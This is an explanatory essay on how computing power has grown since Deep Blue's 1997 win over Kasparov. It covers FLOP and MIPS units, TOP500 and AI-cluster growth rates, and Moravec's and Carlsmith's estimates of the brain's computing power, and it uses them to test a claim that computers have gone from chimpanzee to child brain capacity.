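# Comparing computers with brains: the growth in computing power since Deep Blue and what it says about intelligence

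## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

Comparisons between computers and brains put both on one scale, most often the number of simple operations per second. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made this comparison as early as 1978 in the essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, where he complained that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had settled for computers too weak for their problem. Computers have become vastly faster since then, and writers have described their progress by matching them to animals such as insects and mice. According to one version, computers had about the capacity of a chimpanzee's brain when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and they have since reached the capacity of a child's brain.

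Nobody can check that statement as it stands, since it contains neither a machine's speed nor a unit to measure it in.

### The match of May 1997

IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess. The machine searched possible continuations of a game, about 200 million positions a second according to the company's own history, *Deep Blue*, and scored them by rules that human experts had worked out. Garry Kasparov, who had been world champion for eleven years, first played it in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first that a reigning champion had lost to a computer in regulation play, then won three and drew two. IBM upgraded the machine for a rematch, and Deep Blue won two games and drew three to win the match 3.5 to 2.5, according to NPR's *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago*. No computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match under tournament conditions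 before.

One point over six games is slim evidence of who played better. The result became a landmark because people had long associated chess with intelligence. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a study of contests between people and game-playing programs, concludes that chess had until then been seen, to some extent, as a representative measure of intelligence in both humans and computers. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast in the 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took about forty. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, lists his forecast among the field's early optimistic predictions. *Newsweek* called the match "The Brain's Last Stand". IBM's project manager for Deep Blue, a Mr Tan, later told the South China Morning Post, for *Processing speeds of 10,000 teraflops, possible by 2015*,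 that the match had made the public aware for the first time of how far technology had come.

Computers did not go on to beat people at everything soon after Deep Blue's win, with IBM in the lead, as many observers had expected. An article on the history site Bunk points this out 25 years later. Instead, chess lost standing. According to *Hostages* (2026), it became "nothing more than a game" once a machine could win at it. People still used the date of the win as a milestone, though it was less clear what it measured.

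### Where the comparison comes from

The step from chimpanzee to child seems to be a common comparison rather than anyone's published result. There are many others like it. The technology magazine CIO reported that IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer had passed the processing power of mice, rats and cats, and that the human brain was not far ahead. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of a book on robots, Moravec (1998) equated one million instructions per second with the brainpower of an insect and complained that AI programs had been stuck at that level for decades.

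The nearest published wording is in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a blog post that describes a timeline on which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an ordinary person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. The years are only illustrations, and the post uses them to warn against expecting the steps to take equally long. It argues that, by any objective measure, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial.

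These writers use the same ranking of animals for different quantities: CIO's article is about processing power, a property of hardware, and the blog post is about intelligence. The chimpanzee-to-child claim mixes the two, because "capacity" suggests hardware, while "child" makes most people think of what a child can do.

The claim about computing power tells us about intelligence only if faster hardware leads to more capable AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argues that AI systems tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster computers. If he is right, a rating of hardware is also a rough guide to ability, and the rate at which hardware improves can help estimate when machines will match people.

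### The units

An operation is one elementary step of calculation, such as adding two numbers or checking which is larger. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction to the subject, defines computing as any manipulation of information, arithmetical or not, which is broad enough to include what brains do. It also divides computation into logic, memory and the connections between components. A count of operations covers only the logic, although each of the three affects how well the others perform.

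A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Calculating 2.5 × 1.2 = 3.0 takes one FLOP, and adding sales tax to a thousand prices, with one multiplication each, takes 1,000 FLOP. This total is the same whether the job takes a second or a year.

FLOP/s is the corresponding rate, floating-point operations per second. The Cray-1, the fastest computer in the world in the early 1980s, ran at 130 million FLOP/s, according to ChessBase's *How much faster are computers today?* (2026). At full speed, it would have finished the thousand prices in about eight millionths of a second. Writers often use "FLOPS" for the rate and sometimes for the total, so readers have to check whether a figure is per unit of time before comparing it with another.

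Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, an older unit. An instruction is a single command in the machine's own code, such as fetching a number from memory or adding two numbers. Moravec estimated that 1 MIPS is enough for a program to follow a white line in live video. Instructions differ from floating-point operations because many instructions do no arithmetic and some do several arithmetic operations at once. For rough comparisons, people treat 1 MIPS as a million floating-point operations per second, which is acceptable when the other uncertainties are far larger.

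A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical signals. For example, the neurons that run from the spinal cord to the calf make the calf muscle contract. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron passes signals to another. *Hostages* gives the human brain about 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, which works out to an average of between 1,000 and 12,000 synapses per neuron.

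Those figures are in powers of ten. The small raised number, the exponent, gives the number of zeros after the 1, so 10³ is a thousand and 10⁹ is a billion. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the figure by ten, and adding three multiplies it by a thousand. The prefixes tera, peta and exa stand for 10¹², 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸, so a petaflop machine runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, an essay on human-equivalent processing power, rates machines by the exponent alone: 3.7 for ENIAC, an early electronic computer that carried out fewer than 10,000 instructions per second, and 5.5 for a classic Macintosh. The Macintosh was about sixty times as fast, though the ratings differ by only 1.8.

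A brain estimate is a figure for how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to do what a given brain does. It is not a count of operations in the brain itself, which does no floating-point arithmetic, and it rests on the assumption that a powerful enough computer could in principle perform any mental task the brain performs. A machine's brain-equivalent is its speed divided by a brain estimate. A machine with a brain-equivalent of 0.5 runs at half the estimated rate, but this does not mean it is half as intelligent.

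### Five choices

The sentence "Computers now have the power of a child's brain" can mean that some machine runs at the speed a computer would need to do the work of a child's brain, or that machines can now do what children do. Checking the first reading requires the machine's speed and an estimate of the speed needed to match the brain. Checking the second requires giving a machine and a child the same tasks, and no figure in FLOP/s will help. Two people who read the sentence differently could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it is true. "Anything can be more powerful than anything," the neuroscientist Dean Burnett (2025) wrote in *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, "if you don't care about the specifics." He had the same trouble with a news report that the technology company Meta planned an AI more powerful than the human brain.

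The chimpanzee-to-child claim does not specify which machine is meant, whether to count speed or total computation, which brain estimate to use, where a chimpanzee and a child lie on the scale, or whether "child" refers to hardware or to ability. These questions are best settled in that order, because each answer is used in the next step. Calculating a brain-equivalent requires the machine's speed and a brain estimate, and comparing the result with a chimpanzee requires a figure for the chimpanzee. Conclusions about intelligence require all five answers.

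A claim about the growth in computing power since Deep Blue should first specify the machines being compared, because "computers in 1997" could mean a personal computer, the fastest supercomputer or Deep Blue itself. In 1997 a personal computer ran at just over 100 MIPS, by Moravec's figures. The fastest supercomputer of that December reached 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, according to Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. That is about 15,000 times as fast, if one instruction counts as one operation. Deep Blue was only the 259th most powerful supercomputer when IBM built it, as Carlini (2026) notes in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, and its rating depends heavily on whether one counts its special chess chips. Comparing a 1997 desktop computer with a present-day supercomputer would overstate technical progress, because part of the difference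 comes from a bigger budget.

Comparing brains by speed and by total computation can give opposite answers. Brain estimates are rates, but an AI model is also measured by the total FLOP used to train it. To get a comparable total for a brain, people multiply its rate by a length of life. A comment on the blog post *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* suggests using a billion seconds, or about 31 years, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP for a brain estimated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Measured this way, the supposed increase from chimpanzee to child could be a decrease. A thirty-year-old chimpanzee has lived six times as long as a five-year-old child, so its total is larger unless the child's brain is rated at least six times as fast.

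Some people instead compare size, by setting the number of parameters in an AI model (the numbers that training adjusts) against the number of synapses in a brain. According to *Hostages*, the largest current networks have 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, and the human brain has between a hundred and ten thousand times as many synapses. A machine can be far ahead of a brain on one of these measures and far behind on another.

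The widest disagreement is over the brain estimate. Joe Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for a report published by Open Philanthropy and considered four ways of arriving at a figure. One is to work out how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it does. Another is to take a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, and scale up the computing they need for that job to the whole brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that the task needs more than 10²¹, a million times as much. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that Carlsmith mentions for scale, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is equivalent to 400 human brains on the lower figure and 1/2,500 of a brain on the higher.

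Other writers give different figures. Moravec's is 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) uses 30 petaflops, or 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which models the brain as a computing architecture, gives results from 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 6.24 × 10¹⁸.

That last paper also shows why the spread in estimates matters. It rates a worm, a fruit fly, an ant, a mouse and a human on one scale, and puts the human brain four orders of magnitude above the mouse's. A chimpanzee and a child both fall between the two, so they must be less than four orders of magnitude apart. Published estimates for the human brain alone span almost five orders of magnitude, from Moravec's figure to the top of the paper's range. Choosing a different brain estimate could easily move the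 same machine from below the chimpanzee to above the child.

The paper's scale doesn't include a chimpanzee or a child. Placing them on it requires a rule for extrapolating from one brain to another, which could use the number of neurons, the number of synapses or the volume of the brain. The child's age also has to be specified, because a newborn and a ten-year-old may fall at different points on the scale, and the distance between them may depend on whether the rule counts neurons or synapses.

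The last question is whether the claim is about hardware or ability, since there are cases of each without the other. According to an article in Quartz, computers have had the processing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody knows how to build a tiny robot that fends for itself outdoors, finds its own energy and cooperates with others to build a home. Conversely, Deep Blue beat Kasparov with processing power that Moravec rated at about a thirtieth of a human brain's. Carlsmith cautions that even if his best guesses about computing power are right, creating and training a system as capable as the brain is a substantial challenge beyond building a computer that could run it.

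Testing ability directly also has problems. Canaan and colleagues argue that no game offers a fully fair comparison between a person and a machine. Kasparov complained that he needed rest and Deep Blue did not, and that he had not seen its earlier games before the match. Testing a child would introduce more such differences than testing a chess champion did, such as the child's shorter attention span.

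## Measuring the machines, from Deep Blue to 2026

Deep Blue's speed in 1997 has been rated in several ways. It reached 11 billion FLOP/s on a standard arithmetic test and examined 200 million chess positions a second. Moravec rated its chess chips at 3 million MIPS and the rest of the machine at about 1,000 MIPS. Those two ratings differ by a factor of 3,000, compared with a factor of 10,000 between a mouse's brain and a human's in the ranking of animals quoted earlier. The result of any comparison that starts from Deep Blue therefore depends heavily on how its speed was rated.

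### Where Deep Blue's ratings come from

Deep Blue combined an ordinary supercomputer with chips that could only play chess. The supercomputer was an IBM RS/6000 SP, a set of workstations joined by a fast network. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), who designed the chess chips, describes a machine with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips.

The rating of 11 billion FLOP/s covers only Deep Blue's ordinary processors, not its chess chips. It comes from TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest computers published twice a year since 1993. TOP500 ranks computers by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of simultaneous equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Deep Blue's entry, *SP P2SC 120 MHz*, lists 32 processors, a set of 19,500 equations and a speed of 11.38 billion FLOP/s. Solving that many equations takes about 5 × 10¹² FLOP, so the run lasted about seven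 minutes. By November 1997 Deep Blue had dropped from 259th place to 388th at the same speed, because faster machines had joined the list.

The number of positions Deep Blue could examine per second depended mostly on its chess chips. Each chip contained an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, one for each square of the board, which worked out all the possible moves at the same time. A chip took about ten clock ticks, each lasting 40 to 50 billionths of a second, to examine a position, so it could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. All 480 chips together could have examined about a billion a second, but in play the machine sustained about 200 million. Hsu thought that more work on the software could have made this rate two to four times higher, but his team spent the time on the chess knowledge built into the machine.

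Comparing Deep Blue with other computers requires converting positions per second into ordinary instructions per second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a Deep Blue chip did for one position. At 200 million positions per second, that is up to 8 million MIPS (million instructions per second). At the theoretical rate of a billion positions per second, it is up to 40 million MIPS. Moravec's figure of 3 million MIPS is the same kind of estimate, and would correspond to 15,000 instructions per position if he also started from 200 million positions per second.

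The conversion depends heavily on which program the general-purpose computer is supposed to run. Early in 1997 a hardware fault slowed one test chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed. Hsu says this made it about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a personal computer with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. If so, the commercial program examined between 140,000 and 350,000 positions a second. If the computer ran at 200 MIPS (Moravec gives "over 100" for personal computers of that year), the program used only about 600 to 1,400 instructions per position. At that rate Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second would need between 100,000 and 300,000 MIPS, at most a twenty-fifth or so of Hsu's figure.

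Neither conversion is wrong. Hsu's chips did more work on each position than the commercial program did, because they checked many features, such as king safety and pawn structure. His figure of 40,000 instructions measures the work of imitating the chips, while the smaller figure measures the work of examining a position the way programmers did on ordinary computers.

Even the two ratings of the ordinary part differ. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, Moravec's thousand MIPS is less than a tenth of the Linpack speed. This may be partly because each processor could complete four floating-point operations per tick under ideal conditions, which Linpack comes fairly close to, unlike most programs. TOP500 also lists a peak speed of 15.36 billion FLOP/s, which is exactly 32 processors times 120 million ticks a second times four operations per tick.

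Moravec rated Deep Blue at a thirtieth of a brain. He used his figure for the chess chips because he was comparing the machine with what a chess champion's brain does during a game. With the same brain estimate, his figure for the ordinary part of the machine gives a hundred-thousandth, and Hsu's peak figure gives two-fifths. Moravec also warned that only general-purpose computers can imitate other machines or brains of the same rating. The chess chips could match a much larger ordinary computer at chess, but they could not have done a thirtieth of what a brain does, or even added up a list of prices. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of one built for a single task, but its owner can reprogram it when the task changes.

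The chips are the right measure for a claim about how much computing it took to beat Kasparov, while the Linpack speed is better for a claim about what computers in general could do in 1997. Writers often confuse the two. According to The History of Computing Project's *IBM Deep Blue*, the machine ran at "a trillion Flops" and was the most powerful computer of the year. A trillion instructions per second is a defensible rating for the chips, but they did no floating-point arithmetic, and 258 computers were faster than Deep Blue on Linpack. One of these was another IBM machine with 256 processors of the same type, which was seven times as fast as Deep Blue and ranked 30th, according to TOP500. If it had needed 40,000 operations for each chess position, it would have examined about 2 million positions a second, as many as one of Hsu's chips.

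### Peak speed, sustained speed and precision

A computer's peak speed is how fast it would run if all its circuits were busy on every clock cycle. Real programs run slower, mainly because processors have to wait for data from memory or from other processors. How much slower depends on the program.

LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, is the fastest machine on TOP500's current list. Its peak is 2.736 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. On Linpack it reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸, or 80% of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On HPCG, which resembles scientific programs that move a lot of data, it reached 2.2 × 10¹⁶, less than 1% of its peak. The choice of test also affects how machines compare. Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that Carlsmith used for scale, has a fifth of LineShine's speed on Linpack but almost three-quarters of its speed on HPCG.

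The same problem affects the chips that run AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI devised an index that rates a chip by how many requests it could serve at once while running AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold on this index but only 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit speed. Most of the difference came from a new generation of Nvidia chips with better memory and faster links between chips. The index is calculated, and when Epoch AI checked it by running a real model on one of the new chips, the measured output was about half the calculated figure.

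Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a computer uses to store each number. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal places, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), and a 64-bit number to about sixteen. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Scientists need 64 bits for many simulations, because small rounding errors build up over billions of steps. AI models tolerate rounding much better, so manufacturers design AI chips to do many rough calculations instead of fewer exact ones. A multiplication counts as one FLOP whatever its precision.

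Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, is 126 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit. It runs at 3.17 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 2 × 10¹⁹ in 8-bit and 4 × 10¹⁹ in 4-bit, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

Changing the precision can also reverse a ranking. The American supercomputer El Capitan is slower than LineShine on Linpack, at 1.809 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But on a version of the test that allows lower precision for part of the work, El Capitan reached 1.67 × 10¹⁹, about twice LineShine's 7.92 × 10¹⁸. LineShine has no special circuits for low-precision arithmetic and was only 3.6 times as fast on this version as on Linpack.

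Published speeds for two machines that differ in precision often also differ in whether they are peak or sustained. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) compares how many operations machines perform for the same amount of electricity and finds a gap of two to three orders of magnitude between supercomputers and AI chips. The supercomputer figure is a sustained speed in 64-bit arithmetic, while the highest chip figures are manufacturers' peak speeds in 4-bit arithmetic. For his calculations, Sharma uses a value well below those peaks to allow for time and energy lost in real use.

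A comparison between brains and the computers that run AI models can reasonably use low-precision speeds, because companies run the models at low precision. A claim about growth needs to use the same precision at the start and the end. TOP500 is the easiest source for this because it has Linpack results in 64-bit arithmetic for both 1997 and 2026.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of connected chips that work on one job. To compare clusters built from different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The two largest sites that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the computing power of 2,120,369 H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of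 the Top500* (2026). The larger site therefore has at least 1.06 million H100-equivalents, or a peak speed of about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The computers on the TOP500 list add up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, though that total is for sustained speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

The right quantity for comparing one AI system with one brain is the system's running compute, the FLOP/s needed to operate one copy of it. A company with a million chips uses them to run many copies of a model for many users, and even a single chip can serve several requests at once. Dividing 10²¹ FLOP/s by a brain estimate therefore gives something closer to a number of brains than to the power of one artificial mind. Sharma puts the world's AI computing in 2024 at between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s. At his central estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, that equals between 180,000 and 1.1 million human brains. He describes such figures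 as limits on physical capacity and says they should not be read as a number of minds.

Training compute is a total number of operations rather than a speed. xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the largest known amount according to Epoch AI. A cluster running at a peak speed of 10²¹ FLOP/s could perform that many operations in about six days. LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, would need more than seven years at its Linpack speed, so it is far from the most powerful machine for AI.

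Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes it had on average for a move. People wrote most of its rules for judging a position, and nobody trained it the way companies train AI models today, so it has no training compute to compare with Grok 4's.

### Growth since 1997

The speed of the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list is the best measure of growth over the whole period, because its unit has stayed the same. In June 1997, a month after Deep Blue's win, the fastest was ASCI Red, which Intel built for a United States defence programme. It was the first computer to exceed 10¹² FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. TOP500 gives its Linpack speed as 1.068 × 10¹² FLOP/s. LineShine took first place in June 2026 and kept it in the newest list, which TOP500 (2026) published on 16 November.

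The doubling time follows in three steps:

1. Divide the latest speed by the starting speed. 2.198 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 1.068 × 10¹² = 2.06 million.
2. Work out how many doublings that is. The logarithm of 2.06 million is 6.31 and the logarithm of 2 is 0.301, and 6.31 ÷ 0.301 = 20.97. As a check, 2 multiplied by itself 21 times over is 2,097,152, which is slightly more than 2.06 million.
3. Divide the time by the number of doublings. June 1997 to November 2026 is 353 months, and 353 ÷ 20.97 = 16.8 months.

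The speed of the fastest supercomputer has thus doubled about every 17 months, or grown by 64% a year. Small errors in the starting value barely change this rate over such a long period. Bostrom's figure for December 1997, for example, is 40% above ASCI Red's speed in June, but starting from it changes the doubling time by less than a month. The different ratings of Deep Blue, however, can easily make the starting value wrong by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, which is enough to matter.

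Growth on the list began to slow in 2008, according to The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*. LineShine is only 21% faster than El Capitan, which had led since November 2024. At the average growth rate since 1997, the top speed would have more than doubled in those nineteen months.

Price-performance is harder to follow from 1997 to the present. According to Moravec, a 100-MIPS personal computer cost a few thousand dollars in 1997. At $2,500, it would deliver 40,000 instructions per second per dollar. He found that the computing power a dollar bought had doubled every two years until the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the time he wrote.

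Recent series use other units. Our World in Data charts the speed at which graphics processors, the chips that most AI models run on, do 32-bit arithmetic. It uses peak speeds and purchase prices, and leaves out electricity and cooling. Epoch AI has a series for AI chips that starts in 2023. It divides the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, an article by Heffernan on an investors' website, reports that performance per dollar in that series has grown by about 49% a year. At that rate, it doubles every 21 months.

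If price-performance had grown by 49% a year since 1997, it would now be about 100,000 times higher. If it had kept doubling every year, the rate Moravec observed, it would be about 500 million times higher. The lower figure is probably closer, since hardware growth has slowed since the 1990s, but no single data series covers the whole period to confirm this.

The largest AI clusters have grown much faster. Heffernan cites *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025), which reports that their 16-bit performance grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports the same rate since 2024 for the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which grew even faster in 2023.

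Training compute has grown fastest of all. For the leading language models, it has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). For notable AI models of all kinds, it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025).

Neither AI series goes back to 1997, so their growth since Deep Blue can't be compared with that of the supercomputer series. The table's starting values for clusters and training compute are rough estimates, calculated back from the latest values at the published growth rates. They give an idea of scale but can't be used to check those rates. The latest price-performance value is calculated forward from the 1997 value at 49% a year.

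| Series | Start | Latest | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer (Linpack, 64-bit) | 1.068 × 10¹² FLOP/s, June 1997 | 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, November 2026 | 2.06 million in 29 years | 17 months |
| Price-performance | About 4 × 10⁴ instructions per second per dollar, 1997 | About 4 × 10⁹, 2026 (extrapolated) | About 100,000 in 29 years (extrapolated) | 21 months (measured since 2023) |
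| Largest AI cluster | About 4,300 H100-equivalents, late 2020 (worked back) | At least 1.06 million H100-equivalents, November 2026 | About 240 in 6 years | 9 months |
| Largest training run | About 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 2020 (worked back) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2025 | About 3,100 in 5 years | 5 months |

### Why the series grow at different rates

People often explain all of this growth by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Smaller transistors are faster and leave room for more circuits. Hsu's chess chip had 1.5 million transistors, with features 0.6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. He calculated that with 0.18-micrometre features, a single chip could hold four chess processors and be faster than the whole of Deep Blue as it played in 1997.

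He said another way to get a faster machine was to buy more chips. At least one RS/6000 SP had over 4,000 processors, compared with Deep Blue's 30. A chess machine of that size would have been more than a hundred times as fast without better technology, for anyone "willing to spend the money".

The gain from ASCI Red to LineShine can be broken down in the same way. ASCI Red had 7,264 processor chips, and LineShine has about 45,000, or six times as many. Each LineShine chip has 304 cores, or separate processors, while each ASCI Red chip had one. The clock runs almost eight times as fast, and each core completes about 140 times as many operations per tick on Linpack. Multiplying these factors gives the 2.06 million-fold increase. The faster clock accounts for very little of this increase, most of which came from doing more operations at once.

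Not every program can be split into thousands of parts that run at the same time. A program that has to take its steps one after another would speed up by far less than a factor of two million on LineShine. Clock speeds stopped rising much in the 2000s, when Dennard scaling ended. Until then, smaller transistors had used proportionately less power, so manufacturers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. The Next Platform links the slowdown on the TOP500 list to this change.

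AI clusters became faster by using lower-precision arithmetic as well as better chips and more of them. Heffernan, again citing the 2025 paper, says the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so total performance grew by a factor of slightly more than 2.5 a year. The TOP500 list doesn't count the extra speed of low-precision circuits, because its Linpack benchmark uses 64-bit arithmetic.

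Training compute also depends on how long the chips run, so a company can double it by running the same cluster for twice as long. Heffernan cites Epoch AI's breakdown of yearly growth in training compute for leading models since 2018: 1.7 times from more chips, 1.5 times from longer runs and 1.4 times from faster chips. Multiplied together, these give about 3.6 times a year, which doesn't fully account for the fivefold yearly growth since 2020. In this breakdown, faster chips contribute the least of the three.

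Higher spending explains most of the remaining gap between the series. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year and training compute grows fivefold, the dollar value of the hardware time developers use must grow about 3.4-fold each year, assuming they use it equally well. In the decades before Deep Blue, spending fell. AI researchers of the mid-1960s had access to $10 million computers. By Moravec's account, they had to settle for $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations at the end of that decade. The same computing power became a thousand times cheaper, but the smaller budgets cancelled the gain and kept AI programs at the insect level mentioned earlier. Chess was an exception because its prestige attracted large computer companies.

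Spending also explains why the TOP500 list has become a poor guide to the largest machines. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list are new, the fewest ever, and the list's combined speed grew by 4.4% in six months. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to demand from AI data centres, which take most new hardware and mostly stay off the list. Five large American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

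### Mixing the series

Growth estimates go wrong when they take the starting figure from one data series and the final figure from another. The arithmetic looks normal, but the result can be off by a factor of a hundred or more.

LineShine's speed is 193 million times Deep Blue's Linpack speed. That ratio is 94 times the growth in the fastest supercomputer's speed since 1997, because ASCI Red, the fastest that year, was 94 times as fast as Deep Blue. If the starting point is instead Hsu's figure of 8 × 10¹² instructions per second for Deep Blue's chess chips, the ratio is 275,000. Neither ratio describes how much computers have improved, because Deep Blue was a fairly small supercomputer and its chess chips could do only one job.

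Comparing speeds at different precisions causes the same kind of error. Lux's 4-bit speed is 37 million times ASCI Red's 64-bit speed, but its 64-bit speed is only 297,000 times as high. Comparing machines with different budgets causes an even larger error. The largest AI cluster of 2026 is ten trillion times as fast as a personal computer of 1997.

Dividing a training total by a speed gives a time, not a growth factor. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and ASCI Red ran at 1.068 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so ASCI Red would have needed about 5 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 15 million years, to do the same training.

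The growth figures also provide a first test of the claim that computers have gone from a chimpanzee's brain to a child's. The ranking quoted earlier puts chimpanzee and child less than four orders of magnitude apart. If the fastest supercomputer had matched a chimpanzee's brain in 1997 and the top speed had then doubled every 17 months, it would have grown by four orders of magnitude by early 2016. Computers would then have passed a child's brain at least ten years ago, and "have since reached" would greatly understate the growth in hardware.

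The increase can still look small if one compares a whole supercomputer with a single chip from a later one. Deep Blue with its chess chips rates 8 × 10¹² instructions per second by Hsu's conversion. Each of Lux's more than 4,000 AI chips runs at a little under 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, only about ten times Deep Blue's figure.

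## Rating the brain by a task that computers can also do

Comparing any of these machines with a brain requires an estimate of the brain's computing power, because a brain has no clock and can't run a benchmark such as Linpack. One way to make the estimate is to find a task that both a piece of nervous tissue and a computer can do, work out how many operations per second the computer needs for it, and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), calls this the functional method. If a computer needs a billion operations per second for a task that occupies a thousandth of the brain, the method gives a trillion operations per second for the whole brain.

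The estimate of the brain's computing power depends heavily on the task chosen. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a lot of neural activity, but a computer does it in one FLOP. Moravec puts people's general ability to calculate at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, so rating the brain by mental arithmetic would give an absurdly low figure. Vision is a better choice because brains evolved to do it.

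### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, where the lens projects an image. Moravec chose it because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and because robot vision programs performed similar operations. It holds about 100 million neurons of five kinds, according to *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998). Light-sensitive cells pass signals through three kinds of intermediate cells to the ganglion cells, whose million fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre signals an edge (a change in brightness across space) or motion (a change in brightness over time) in one patch of the image.

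The calculation has four steps:

1. The retina makes a million detections for each image, one per fibre.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so an image takes 10⁶ × 100 = 10⁸ instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10⁸ × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, roughly 100,000 times the retina's, so matching the brain takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.

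Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate pictures. Carlsmith notes that Moravec knew people can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. If a program had to match that, the estimate would be five times as high, so using ten images a second may make it too low.

A rate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, divided among 100 billion neurons, is 1,000 per neuron. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that produce the same results as groups of about a thousand neurons without imitating the neurons. He based his forecasts of human-level machines on the 10¹⁴ figure and cited Deep Blue's match with Kasparov as support.

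### Scaling from the retina to the brain

Moravec was already using the figure of 10⁹ operations per second for the retina in the 1980s, but he reached a different estimate for the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. For his 1998 book he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. This change alone cut every machine's brain-equivalent by a factor of ten.

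The gap is even wider with the neuron counts that Moravec gave in 1998. A brain with 100 billion neurons has a thousand times as many as a retina with 100 million, so scaling by neuron count puts the brain at 10¹² operations per second. By that estimate, ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of June 1997, was equivalent to slightly more than one brain, and computers had caught up with the human brain in the year of Deep Blue's win. Scaling by volume makes ASCI Red equivalent to only about 0.01 brains, so computers still had to become about a hundred times faster.

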